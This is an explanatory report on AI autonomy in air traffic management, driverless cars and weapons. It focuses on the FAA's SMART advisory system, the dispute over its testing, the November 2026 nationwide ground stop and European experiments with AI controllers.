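# AI-Based Autonomy in Air Traffic Control, Driverless Cars and City Traffic, and How Military Rules Differ

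## What autonomy means in the air, on the road and in weapons

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. An autopilot that holds an altitude has little autonomy compared with a taxi that crosses a city with no one in the driver's seat. AI has widened the range of tasks that people hand over to machines. It now advises US air traffic managers, drives passengers through several American cities and adjusts traffic light timing. Armed forces use it to find targets and, reportedly, in a few weapons, to attack them.

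These fields use different terms for autonomy and classify it by different criteria. Road engineers grade a car's software by how much of the driving it does. Armed forces grade a weapon by who picks the target. Air traffic authorities mostly divide the work by how much time remains before two aircraft could collide. Even the word "autonomous" is disputed. Road engineers have officially discouraged it, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

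### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

Many automated systems follow rules that an engineer wrote. One is TCAS, a device on airliners that warns pilots of an imminent collision. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II) Tutorial* (Suchy, 2024) describes its basic test, which divides the distance to another aircraft by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. TCAS warns the pilots if the result, in seconds, is below a threshold and a similar test for altitude is also met. Anyone can work out by hand what TCAS should do in a given encounter and compare that with what it does.

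Written rules can still produce unnecessary alerts. Suchy, who manages the TCAS programme at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes alerts that fully meet the technical specification even though the aircraft were not going to collide, especially when they level off 1,000 feet apart. But engineers can trace such an alert to the rule that produced it and change that rule.

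Learned components have no such rule to inspect. Engineers collect examples, such as a very large set of street images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its output matches the marks. Nobody wrote the resulting behaviour, which depends on all the weights together. It is hard to specify because no engineer can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values so as to include a child in a costume and a man half hidden behind a van. In practice the examples and a target error rate serve as the specification, which therefore omits any situation the examples don't include.

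Testing is also harder because testers can try only a sample of the possible scenes, and success on one does not guarantee success on another that looks almost the same. The evidence is therefore largely statistical, and showing that failures are rare takes long tests. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn), which drops to 5% when λn is about 3. So after *n* hours without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. To show fewer than one failure in a million hours, they need about three million hours without one, in conditions that match real use. Retraining can change behaviour in any scene, so strictly speaking the count restarts with each new version. US military policy similarly requires retesting when a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine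 learning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

How much authority a machine has is separate from how it acquired its behaviour. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s, long before modern machine learning. An advanced learned model, by contrast, may only suggest a plan to an official, who can ignore it.

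### Advising, acting under supervision and acting alone

An advisory system has the least authority because it only recommends an action, which a human may accept or refuse. A supervised system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Other systems act with nobody able to intervene.

Military writers describe the human's role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and attacking. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, matches three such descriptions to the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can select targets itself, but an operator can monitor and halt the attack. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon, once activated,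 selects and attacks targets without further intervention.

These phrases are easy to misread. A "fire and forget" missile counts as having a human in the loop because a person chose its target, even though nobody steers it after launch. The category also depends on more than the hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each attack, which puts the human "in" the loop. A change of orders could apparently move the drone from one category to another, so an inspector could not tell which one applied by examining only the machine.

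The standard scheme for cars is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation anywhere). The levels depend on who does the moment-to-moment work of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to events, but not choosing the destination.

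At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, while a human driver watches the road, supervises the software and does everything else. At Level 3, the software does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within set conditions and also brings the car to safety if something goes wrong, so nobody on board needs to be able to drive. SAE International reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5.

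Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* points out that the levels describe features, and one car may have several at different levels. The levels also describe the roles that designers assigned, regardless of what people actually do, so a driver who ignores the road while a driver-assistance feature is running is still the driver. SAE International's scheme sets no performance requirements, so a level is not a safety rating.

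Both advice and supervision depend on a human checking the machine's output carefully. This is a weak point because people tend to accept the output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. The bias can get worse as the machine improves, because a supervisor who has seen a thousand correct outputs has little reason to study the next one. By the end of a long shift, a formal right to refuse the machine's output may offer little protection.

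### Limits, fallbacks and evidence of safety

No current system works everywhere, so its makers must state its operational design domain. This is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work, including places, weather, speeds and road types. A claim that a car is safe means little unless it specifies those conditions. Newly Possible gives freeway traffic jams and a particular neighbourhood in good weather as examples of such domains.

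Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves those conditions. At Level 2 the human driver takes over, while at Level 4 the car must respond on its own. SAE International gives the example of a Level 4 car that has a failure in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, parks at the roadside and summons help. Some fleets add remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the car while it keeps driving itself.

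The fallback for a driverless car is usually a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. A stop in the middle of a traffic lane can meet that definition, even though the car may block an ambulance. Aircraft have a harder problem because they cannot stop in flight. For a weapon, the natural fallback is to break off the attack or ask the operator.

Engineers who cannot fully test a complex system can add a runtime monitor, a simple, separately checked device or program that overrides the system when it is about to do something unsafe. For instance, a learned program might choose a car's path while the monitor calculates the stopping distance from a fixed formula and brakes if the gap ahead is too short. Testers can then concentrate much of their effort on the formula. However, the monitor covers only dangers that an engineer could write down as a rule, and it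 fails if its sensors miss the obstacle.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that a driverless taxi service is safe enough to run in one district at night. Narrower claims support it, such as that the cars detect pedestrians in the dark and stop safely after losing a sensor, and each has its own tests or records. The weakness of a safety case is that it can omit a hazard. The developer usually writes it, and a reviewer has to notice what is missing.

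### Three layers that keep aircraft apart

In aviation, authority depends heavily on time. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, divides collision prevention into three layers.

The earliest layer is planning, which ICAO calls strategic conflict management. Much of it is flow management, which means arranging routes and departure times so that traffic does not exceed what airports and airspace can handle. According to LibreTexts' *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)*, this work can begin a year before the flights. EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025), which governs the work in Europe, divides it into planning seven or more days ahead, planning in the last six days, and adjustments on the day itself. Planners first look for spare capacity, for example by splitting a busy block of airspace between more controllers. They then reroute flights,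 and if that is not enough, they hold aircraft on the ground with assigned departure times. SMART, the AI system for advising US air traffic managers, belongs to this layer.

Separation comes next, and controllers usually handle it minutes ahead. They keep aircraft at least a minimum distance apart, commonly five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically for airliners at cruising height, by telling pilots to turn, climb or change speed. Ground-based software warns them of conflicts up to two minutes ahead, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European research partnership. In some conditions pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye instead. *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, given to a Senate subcommittee, says that in March 2026 the agency suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in several classes of busy airspace, and that controllers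 must now use radar.

Humans are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart. In *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, a NASA study, Wing, Lacher and colleagues (2025) find no basis in US regulations for letting an operator rely on automation to keep its aircraft apart from others. They also note that nobody has quantified the collision risk that remains under human controllers. This complicates any proposal to automate the work, because a regulator will want a measured failure rate for the machine but has no human figure to compare it with.

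Collision avoidance is the last layer, acting seconds ahead when separation has already failed. On airliners, TCAS works independently of controllers and tells pilots to climb or descend. ICAO does not let designers count this protection when they calculate whether separation is safe enough, so an automated separation system would have to be safe enough without it.

### How long a human has to step in

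Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Under firm braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 14 metres, to stop. That leaves 16 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for a Level 2 driver to see the pedestrian, realise that the software is not braking and press the pedal. At Level 3, SAE International expects the software to keep driving for at least several seconds after it prompts the driver to take over. The car travels 69 metres in five seconds at this speed, so the extra time helps only if the system detects the problem early.

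Two airliners meeting head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, or one nautical mile every four seconds. A controller who gets the full two minutes' warning sees the conflict while the aircraft are still 30 nautical miles apart. TCAS, with a surveillance range of 14 nautical miles, detects the other aircraft about 56 seconds before they would meet. It tells the pilot to climb or descend at most 35 seconds before, when the aircraft are just under nine nautical miles apart. Suchy allows the pilot five seconds to react, which leaves 30 seconds. At the usual rate of 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft can climb roughly 700 feet in that time, which is the upper end of the vertical gap that TCAS is designed to produce.

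So the pilot has more time than the driver and an easier task. TCAS has already calculated which way to go, whereas the Level 2 driver has to detect the software's mistake unaided.

Weapons have no single figure, because the time available depends on the weapon and the target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a concern raised at a Washington hearing in September 2026 that software may produce targets faster than people can check them. A slower attack gives the commander time to think, but the situation can change before the weapons arrive. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a group of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is then unclear whether the original approval covers a search for each tank separately.

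Four questions apply to any of these systems, whether it plans flights or fires missiles. What may the machine decide, and in which conditions? What evidence supports giving it that authority, and does the evidence come from the version now in use? How does it fail, and what happens in the seconds or hours afterwards? Who can correct it, with what information, and how long do they have?

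## SMART, the AI system that advises US air traffic managers

SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, is an advisory system for flow management. It forecasts congestion and recommends other routes or departure times. The FAA began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it to the whole country on 10 November. Three days later, a communications failure led the agency to halt departures nationwide for nearly five hours. The timing raised suspicion that SMART was responsible, but the findings published since then point to a different cause. A dispute over how well the FAA tested SMART began before the failure and continues.

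### What the FAA bought

The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the 22 June contract announcement, describes two linked products from the startup Air Space Intelligence. The first, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), is to become the core technical system of the FAA's national command centre. It combines flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions to estimate how much traffic is coming and how much the airspace system can handle. The second, SMART, is an addition to FMDS that uses those estimates to coordinate schedules and routes before aircraft depart. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, the contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, or about $73 million a year. The $875 million pays for both products, though press reports often give it as the price of SMART.

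The FAA says it is buying SMART because its staff now work with scattered information. Weather, airport capacity and traffic data sit in different systems, and controllers often have to consult several screens and spreadsheets. Airlines plan from their own data and on their own timelines. As a result, people may notice clashes between plans only when flights are at the gate, taxiing or in the air, according to the FAA fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*. Officials hope to find such clashes days, weeks or months ahead. The fact sheet calls SMART a "planning layer" and says controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft. Researchers are still testing software that separates aircraft itself, which is much harder to build.

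Air Space Intelligence already had a similar product for airlines, called Flyways. Rose (2026) visited Alaska Airlines, which has used Flyways since 2021, for *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*. The software suggests routes, and dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights, choose which to use. Alaska credits it with saving roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. Delta and United also use it.

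Skeptics reasonably doubt that this success will carry over to the national airspace. Alaska runs about 1,500 flights a day and can judge a route by its own interests, while the FAA has to consider whether a shortcut for one airline pushes another airline's flight into a queue. Alaska's savings show that the software can find shorter routes, but they are little evidence of whether it can divide crowded airspace among airlines.

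### How a recommendation reaches a controller

Suppose forecasters expect thunderstorms along the Gulf coast, and a flight is due to leave Tampa for Dallas in two hours. SMART takes in about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and the number of controllers on duty. It uses these to predict where the storms will be when the flight reaches the area, and how busy each block of airspace will be then.

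The FAA currently closes off stormy airspace in large rectangular boxes. Storms are irregular, and aircraft could often pass safely through gaps between them. In this example, SMART finds a gap that should be open at the right time and recommends a route through it.

According to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), the recommendation goes first to a team of specialists at a single site near Washington. They decide whether to pass it to the command centre, which relays it to the air traffic facilities concerned. Controllers there receive it "for consideration". If the local facility agrees, controllers can clear the flight along the new route, and they keep it apart from other aircraft in the usual way.

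So the software's recommendations pass through at least three groups of people before they affect an aircraft. It is less clear what happens when those groups disagree. In October, members of Congress asked the FAA whether a controller could still override a recommendation after the facility's managers had accepted it, and whether anyone would record the override.

### Why a short rush causes a long delay

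Flow management is mostly about queues, so forecasts matter a great deal. For example, an airport might be able to land 30 aircraft an hour, while airlines schedule 40 arrivals an hour for two hours, then 20 an hour.

| Hour | Aircraft arriving | Aircraft landing | Queue at end of hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

The queue peaks at 20 aircraft and clears two hours after the rush ends. Over the four hours it averages 10 aircraft, so the total wait is 4 × 10 = 40 aircraft-hours, an average of 20 minutes for each of the 120 flights. A flight that arrives at the peak, with 20 aircraft ahead of it, waits 40 minutes.

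This runway is busy for the whole four hours, so better planning cannot make it land the 120 aircraft any sooner. But planners can have aircraft wait at the gate, which burns far less fuel than circling. With months of notice, airlines can build the wait into the timetable, and passengers then book a later flight and never notice a delay. To reduce the total waiting time, planners have to find unused capacity, for example by moving some flights to a quiet hour before the rush or to another airport.

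The result depends heavily on the capacity forecast. If low cloud cuts the landing rate from 30 to 25 an hour, the queue peaks at 30 aircraft and takes six hours to clear after the rush. This one-sixth loss of capacity triples the total wait to 120 aircraft-hours. If planners instead wrongly expect low cloud and release only 25 aircraft an hour towards an airport that could have landed 30, the airport loses five landing slots every hour and cannot recover them later in the day.

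### What the autumn trial measured

By the FAA's count on 10 November, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes since September. They saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each, or about 30 hours of flying and 14,400 gallons in total. The trial had run for 50 days, so SMART contributed to three or four reroutes a day.

The best single result was a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. The trial was around Washington, but this route goes nowhere near the city, so there is some doubt about which flights the FAA counted and how it chose them.

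The averages also lack a comparison group. Traffic managers rerouted flights around storms long before SMART, so the useful comparison is with what they would have done that day without it. A route that saves ten minutes compared with the original flight plan might save only two, or none, compared with the route an experienced manager would have chosen. The averages don't show how accurate the forecasts were either. An evaluator would want to know how often the predicted congestion appeared, how often a predicted gap in a storm closed early, and how many recommendations the specialists rejected.

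Effects on other flights are harder to see and could cancel the benefit. Take the rush in the example above, and suppose that a reroute brings one flight to the airport ten minutes earlier. At 40 arrivals an hour, it overtakes six or seven others. Each landing takes two minutes, so the rerouted flight lands about 13 minutes sooner and each of the flights it overtook lands two minutes later. The average for rerouted flights looks excellent, while the total delay at the airport has not changed at all. (The fuel saved en route would still be real if the new path were shorter, though the other aircraft would burn more while they waited.)

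A better trial would not be difficult to run. SMART could produce recommendations every day, but the specialists would forward them only on randomly chosen days. The FAA could then compare the two sets of days by total delay for all flights, including those not covered by SMART's recommendations. This would take months because the weather varies so much.

When the FAA launched SMART, members of Congress understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national rollout. Counted from 21 September, those 90 days would have ended on 20 December, but the agency expanded the system on day 50.

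### Objections from Congress, the union and former officials

The first organised objection was a letter of 9 October in which more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause SMART until the agency had explained its testing (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They were concerned that the trial covered the airspace where an airliner and a military helicopter had collided in January 2025, killing 67 people, and asked why the FAA had chosen that airspace. Several sources had also told them that front-line staff learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all.

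They asked whether the FAA had formally decided that SMART was ready for service, and whether it had completed and signed the safety risk document its own rules require or waived any steps to meet the launch date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather or with incomplete data. They pointed to a White House memorandum that classes AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, arrange an independent review of its likely effects and train its operators. The FAA might argue that SMART falls outside this category because it only advises, but that would exempt it from tests that could show whether its advice is good.

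On 13 October most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, to investigate. They wanted it to examine the FAA's management of safety risks, its performance measures, and its strategy for developing and deploying the system (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). They worried that SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". The office can publish findings and recommend changes, but it has no power to switch SMART off.

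Officials replied that people remain in charge. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at the launch that a human would always manage US airspace and that SMART only supplied better information. He has also called it essentially "dumb AI". These replies address the fear that software might take control, but not the main request, for test results.

The worry about hallucination is hard to assess without knowing what kind of model SMART uses, which the lawmakers also asked. Hallucination usually means that a language model has made up a fact. A numerical forecasting model is more likely to fail by giving a precise, plausible prediction that turns out to be wrong, which can mislead a traffic manager just as badly.

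On launch day, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for an immediate suspension. A conversation with FAA chief Bryan Bedford eased some of his concerns, but he still signed the October letter and asked for independently verified tests and feedback from controllers.

The controllers' union has been more welcoming than the lawmakers. In April its head called such software a possible "force multiplier" that would not compete with controllers, according to an NPR transcript kept by Stealth Edit Watch. The union has long complained about staffing, and told Congress in 2015 that the shortage of controllers had reached crisis level. About 3,000 of the roughly 14,000 controllers it represents are trainees. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, reported on launch day that critics did not expect SMART to solve the larger problems of air traffic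 control. Bedford replies that smoother traffic will ease controllers' workload. That is plausible, but the trial counted minutes and gallons and did not measure workload.

Former FAA officials have been cautious about SMART but have not opposed it. Mike O'Donnell, who spent 17 years at the FAA, told Ortutay and Funk that the agency needs a way to verify SMART's output before it reaches controllers, and that earning trust will take "a while". Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, said that no other country has a comparable tool in operation, although Europe is testing one. If he is right, the FAA will have to establish a safety record for SMART without relying on another country's.

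On 24 November, after the national rollout, 24 House Democrats wrote again. They criticised the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and said they had still received no substantive evidence of validation. They also raised reports of retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). They wanted answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly.

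### Can the people in the chain catch a bad recommendation?

Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, has given much the same answer as Duffy, saying that the AI does the computation and the human operator is "the judge". That is a safeguard only if the operator can tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

Some recommendations are easy to check. A controller who sees a storm on the display will refuse a route that goes through it. But SMART's most valuable recommendations concern things that nobody can see yet. It may predict that a gap will still be open in 90 minutes, or that holding a dozen flights in Atlanta will prevent a queue in New York. A specialist would need a second forecast from a different source to check such a prediction properly.

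SMART's main attraction is that it puts everything on one platform, but this also makes its recommendations harder to check. If a data stream reports an airport's capacity as 30 instead of 25, for example, the error can affect both the recommendation and the information the specialist uses to check it. The old separate screens were inefficient, but a person moving between them might notice that two of them disagreed.

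So three groups of reviewers may not provide three independent checks. If each group independently caught 80% of bad recommendations, only 0.8% (0.2³) would get past all three. But if all three rely on the same faulty picture, they will tend to miss the same ones, and close to 20% could get through. The share could be higher still if the command centre assumes that the specialists have checked the details and the local facility assumes that the command centre has.

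Traffic managers often have hours to check a recommendation, while a driver may have only 1.2 seconds to notice that the software is not braking. The managers can telephone an airline or ask a facility how many controllers it expects to have, but they may not do so for the two-hundredth recommendation of a stormy day. The signatories of the 9 October letter cited research showing that automation bias is worse among overworked people, and the FAA is short of staff. Alaska Airlines dispatchers distrusted Flyways at first and came to trust it once they saw good results, which is sensible but can also lead people to stop checking.

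An error by SMART has milder consequences than an error on the road. A poor recommendation wastes time and fuel, but controllers still keep aircraft separated to prevent collisions. The danger is indirect, because a wrong forecast could send too many aircraft into one block of airspace at once, and the controller there would have to slow or divert them when workload is heaviest. The human veto therefore protects rather poorly against subtly wrong plans, though it works well against visibly unsafe routes.

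The FAA could measure how well the veto works by logging which recommendations managers accept and refuse. But the refusal rate alone is ambiguous, since a rate near zero could mean that the advice is excellent or that nobody is reading it. A better test would be to plant bad recommendations in training exercises and count how often managers accept them.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, radar and radio signals began cutting in and out at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. At times the problem affected both the main lines and the backups. Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, an order that keeps departing aircraft on the ground while those already flying continue to their destinations. Scribner (2026) reported in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* that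 the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely.

Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., four and three-quarter hours after the trouble began. The ground stop was the longest nationwide one since 11 September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but said the ground stop had not directly caused all of them. AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* gives a later figure of 16,000. An estimated 1.5 million passengers had their flights cancelled.

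The immediate cause was a flood of data. The FAA's network carries both radar information and the radio links between controllers and pilots, and routers direct the traffic on it. That afternoon the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, more than its older equipment could handle. Technicians traced the flood to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from both.

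It took longer to explain why the flood had started, and the explanation changed several times. Boggs (2026) reports in *What caused the FAA ground stop?* that on 14 November Duffy blamed a router fault during routine maintenance, but left open whether the equipment or the contractor was responsible. In an account dated the next day, the FAA described the flood but listed the root cause as still under investigation. The agency switched off the function responsible on more than 60 similar routers. Duffy then criticised L3Harris for being slow to find the problem, while the router's maker, Juniper, said its device had worked as the installer configured it. Hanson (2026) sets out these competing accounts in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*.

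L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse.

Bedford gave the most detailed account a day later, in testimony to a House committee. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians first tried to install the El Dorado router on 21 October and failed. The fibre line turned out to be flawed. When they returned on 13 November, the router again had trouble joining the network, and the technician "forced it through". This set off a cascade that began on a backup copper line and spread across the network.

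These accounts disagree mainly about blame. A flawed line, a forced installation and two incompatible routers could all have contributed to the same flood, and each party has stressed the factors it was not responsible for. The exception is Bedford, who said he took full responsibility as head of the agency. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer to change the router's software, so the permanent repair had not yet been made at the start of December.

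### Whether SMART played any part

The only evidence against SMART is timing. The FAA ruled it out, saying that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. That argument is incomplete on its own, because software can overload a shared network without sending anything to a controller's screen. Denials from officials and Air Space Intelligence do not settle the matter either, because both have an interest in the answer.

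The physical evidence is much stronger. The flood came from two identified sites and subsided when technicians blocked them. The first attempt to install the El Dorado router failed on 21 October, almost three weeks before SMART went national. Another new router in Texas malfunctioned after it was installed a few weeks before the outage. L3Harris and Juniper each had a strong motive to blame something else, but their public explanations concern routers, wiring and configuration. Skinner (2026), in *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing*, also links the outage to an upgrade of the telecommunications network. Like the San Francisco blackout that stalled driverless taxis, this was an infrastructure failure. A later investigation is unlikely to find that SMART caused it, though the detailed findings so far come from the FAA and its contractors.

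The outage bears on a question that lawmakers put to the FAA on 24 November about how air traffic control would stay reliable if SMART went down. While SMART is new, the answer should be simple, because traffic managers can return to the methods they used in August. Losing FMDS would be harder to handle once it is the command centre's core system, because an outage would remove the estimates of traffic and capacity as well as the recommendations built on them. The FAA would then need a backup that does not fail for the same reason as the main system. Its communications lines had no such backup on 13 November.

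## Experiments in which AI separates aircraft

Controllers still decide how to keep aircraft apart. Their software predicts flight paths and warns of conflicts, but it does not choose the turn or climb that resolves one, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). SMART, the AI system that advises US air traffic managers, does not make that choice either. Two European projects, neither in operational use, are trying to automate the decision. Project Bluebird tests AI agents, programs that take the controller's place, in a simulated copy of English airspace. ARGOS, a prototype at Maastricht in the Netherlands, would handle the easy flights and leave the rest to people.

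Researchers have worked on the problem for more than fifty years. Carvell and colleagues, most of whom work for the UK air traffic provider NATS, attribute the slow progress partly to research that uses simplified versions of the job. In *An Autonomous Free Airspace En-route Controller using Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques* (2020), for example, a neural network steered about 1,300 randomly generated flights a day across a circle 300 kilometres wide. The traffic was as dense as in Maastricht's airspace, but a real sector has an irregular border, set procedures and neighbouring controllers who expect each flight at an agreed height.

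### Bluebird's copy of English airspace

NATS runs Bluebird with the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for AI) and the University of Exeter. The project started with £3 million in funding and aimed to build the first AI system to control airspace in live trials, according to CANSO's *Propelling the application of artificial intelligence in air traffic control*.

Much of the effort has gone into the simulator described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026). It reproduces the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights. An agent receives each aircraft's position, height, heading, speed, flight plan and current instructions. It also receives the wind forecast, but not the actual wind. Real aircraft of the same type climb and descend at different rates, so the simulator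 picks each path at random from a model trained on past flights. The simulated pilots can also respond after a short delay.

An agent can issue eleven kinds of instruction. It can tell an aircraft to turn, hold its heading or fly direct to a waypoint. It can order an immediate climb or descent, or a descent that reaches a given height by a given point. The remaining instructions are to change speed or rate of climb, or to contact the next sector.

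The team has built five mature agents. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program controls simulated traffic by trial and error and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. This takes many thousands of simulated hours, but the simulator can run a single sector at 50 times normal speed. The two agents that were formally tested in 2025, Hawk and Falcon, don't use reinforcement learning, so their published grades are no evidence of how well a learned controller would do. Hawk follows a decision tree that engineers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon starts with a planned path for each aircraft, varies the waypoints and heights, keeps the better versions and repeats.

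### Grading the agents as trainees

Bluebird used the test from the NATS training college. New controllers there take a five-month basic course, with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, and then sit exam exercises they have not seen before. Carvell and colleagues rebuilt both sets in the simulator and kept the exam exercises hidden from the agents' developers. Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then read the reports and graded each skill, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

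| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Hawk improved because its developers could act on the written comments. In January, several aircraft left the sector at the wrong height, and the assessor found Hawk's plans short-sighted. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk looked for conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position in advance.

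Both agents failed on safety even though they never let two aircraft get too close. The college teaches trainees to *ensure* separation, which means that the aircraft must stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions. Suppose one aircraft has to climb past the height of another crossing its path. A good trainee stops the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and resumes it once the two have passed. A weaker trainee clears the whole climb because the aircraft are predicted to miss each other, but they may then collide if the first climbs slowly or its radio fails. The assessor noted six failures by Hawk to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

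The instructors' judgement matters here because the count of losses of separation is almost worthless as evidence. Ninety minutes without one shows, with 95% confidence, only that an agent loses separation less than about twice an hour (3 ÷ 1.5). An instructor can fail an agent for a risky climb even if it doesn't cause a loss of separation.

That judgement varies somewhat between instructors. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.59 and 0.64 on two standard measures, where 1 means identical rankings. Carvell and colleagues call this strong, though "moderate" seems fairer, and a borderline grade could change with a different assessor. They also found that instructors were about as consistent in scoring agents as in scoring trainees.

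The exam is also only the first stage of training. It leaves out radio communication, and the agents did not have to negotiate with neighbouring sectors. In an account published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic providers, the project team attributed one agent's result to a lack of processing power and said its logic was sound. That may be right, but a controller has to decide in time, so slow computation is still a failing.

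Bluebird planned a "shadow" trial for 2026 as its next step, according to Karp and Iannotta in the magazine *Aerospace America*. Live data would flow one way out of the control centre at Swanwick, and an agent would direct digital copies of the aircraft while controllers handled the real ones. Comparing their performance would be complicated, because as soon as the agent turns an aircraft that the human left alone, the two are managing different traffic, and by the end of an hour they may face few of the same problems. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still listed the trial as an aim, and there appears to be no public report of it taking place.

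The simulator has found a use sooner than the agents. NATS (2026) used a version of it to assess trainee controllers in autumn 2025.

### ARGOS and the quiet hours

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre controls traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. It handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026). ARGOS began there as an idea for software that could do the controllers' job between one and three in the morning.

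Most automation in control rooms is added one task at a time. EUROCONTROL's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) rejects this approach because it leads to a stage at which software makes most of the decisions and a person monitors it, a job people do badly. The Maastricht team chose instead to automate simple flights completely and then widen the definition of "simple". Controllers would still make all the decisions about complex flights.

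ARGOS tries to send each flight straight to its exit point, climb it early and bring it down late. It must also keep flights apart by a distance that grows the further ahead it predicts. Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* gives this distance as 5 nautical miles now, 6 miles at one minute ahead and 8 miles at eight minutes. So if two aircraft are due to pass 7 miles apart in eight minutes, ARGOS treats them as a conflict, although 7 miles is legal. The 2019 version required only 6.5 miles at eight minutes. The wider margin leads to more interventions but leaves more room for forecast errors.

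ARGOS can instruct aircraft to change height, route, transponder code and radio frequency. It sends these instructions as text over a data link and checks what the aircraft transmits back. After ordering a climb, for instance, it compares the height it ordered with the height the pilots have selected, which can reveal a wrong entry before the aircraft reaches the wrong height.

Machine learning has a supporting role. Trained models estimate how fast an aircraft will fly, climb and descend from its type, airline, airports and the temperature. The Maastricht team has also trained a model to recognise simple flights. Carvell and colleagues describe the method that finds solutions as a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. The design also requires ARGOS to answer controllers' questions, such as why a flight is not yet climbing or what rate of climb a solution assumes. Answering such questions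 is much easier with rules than with a neural network.

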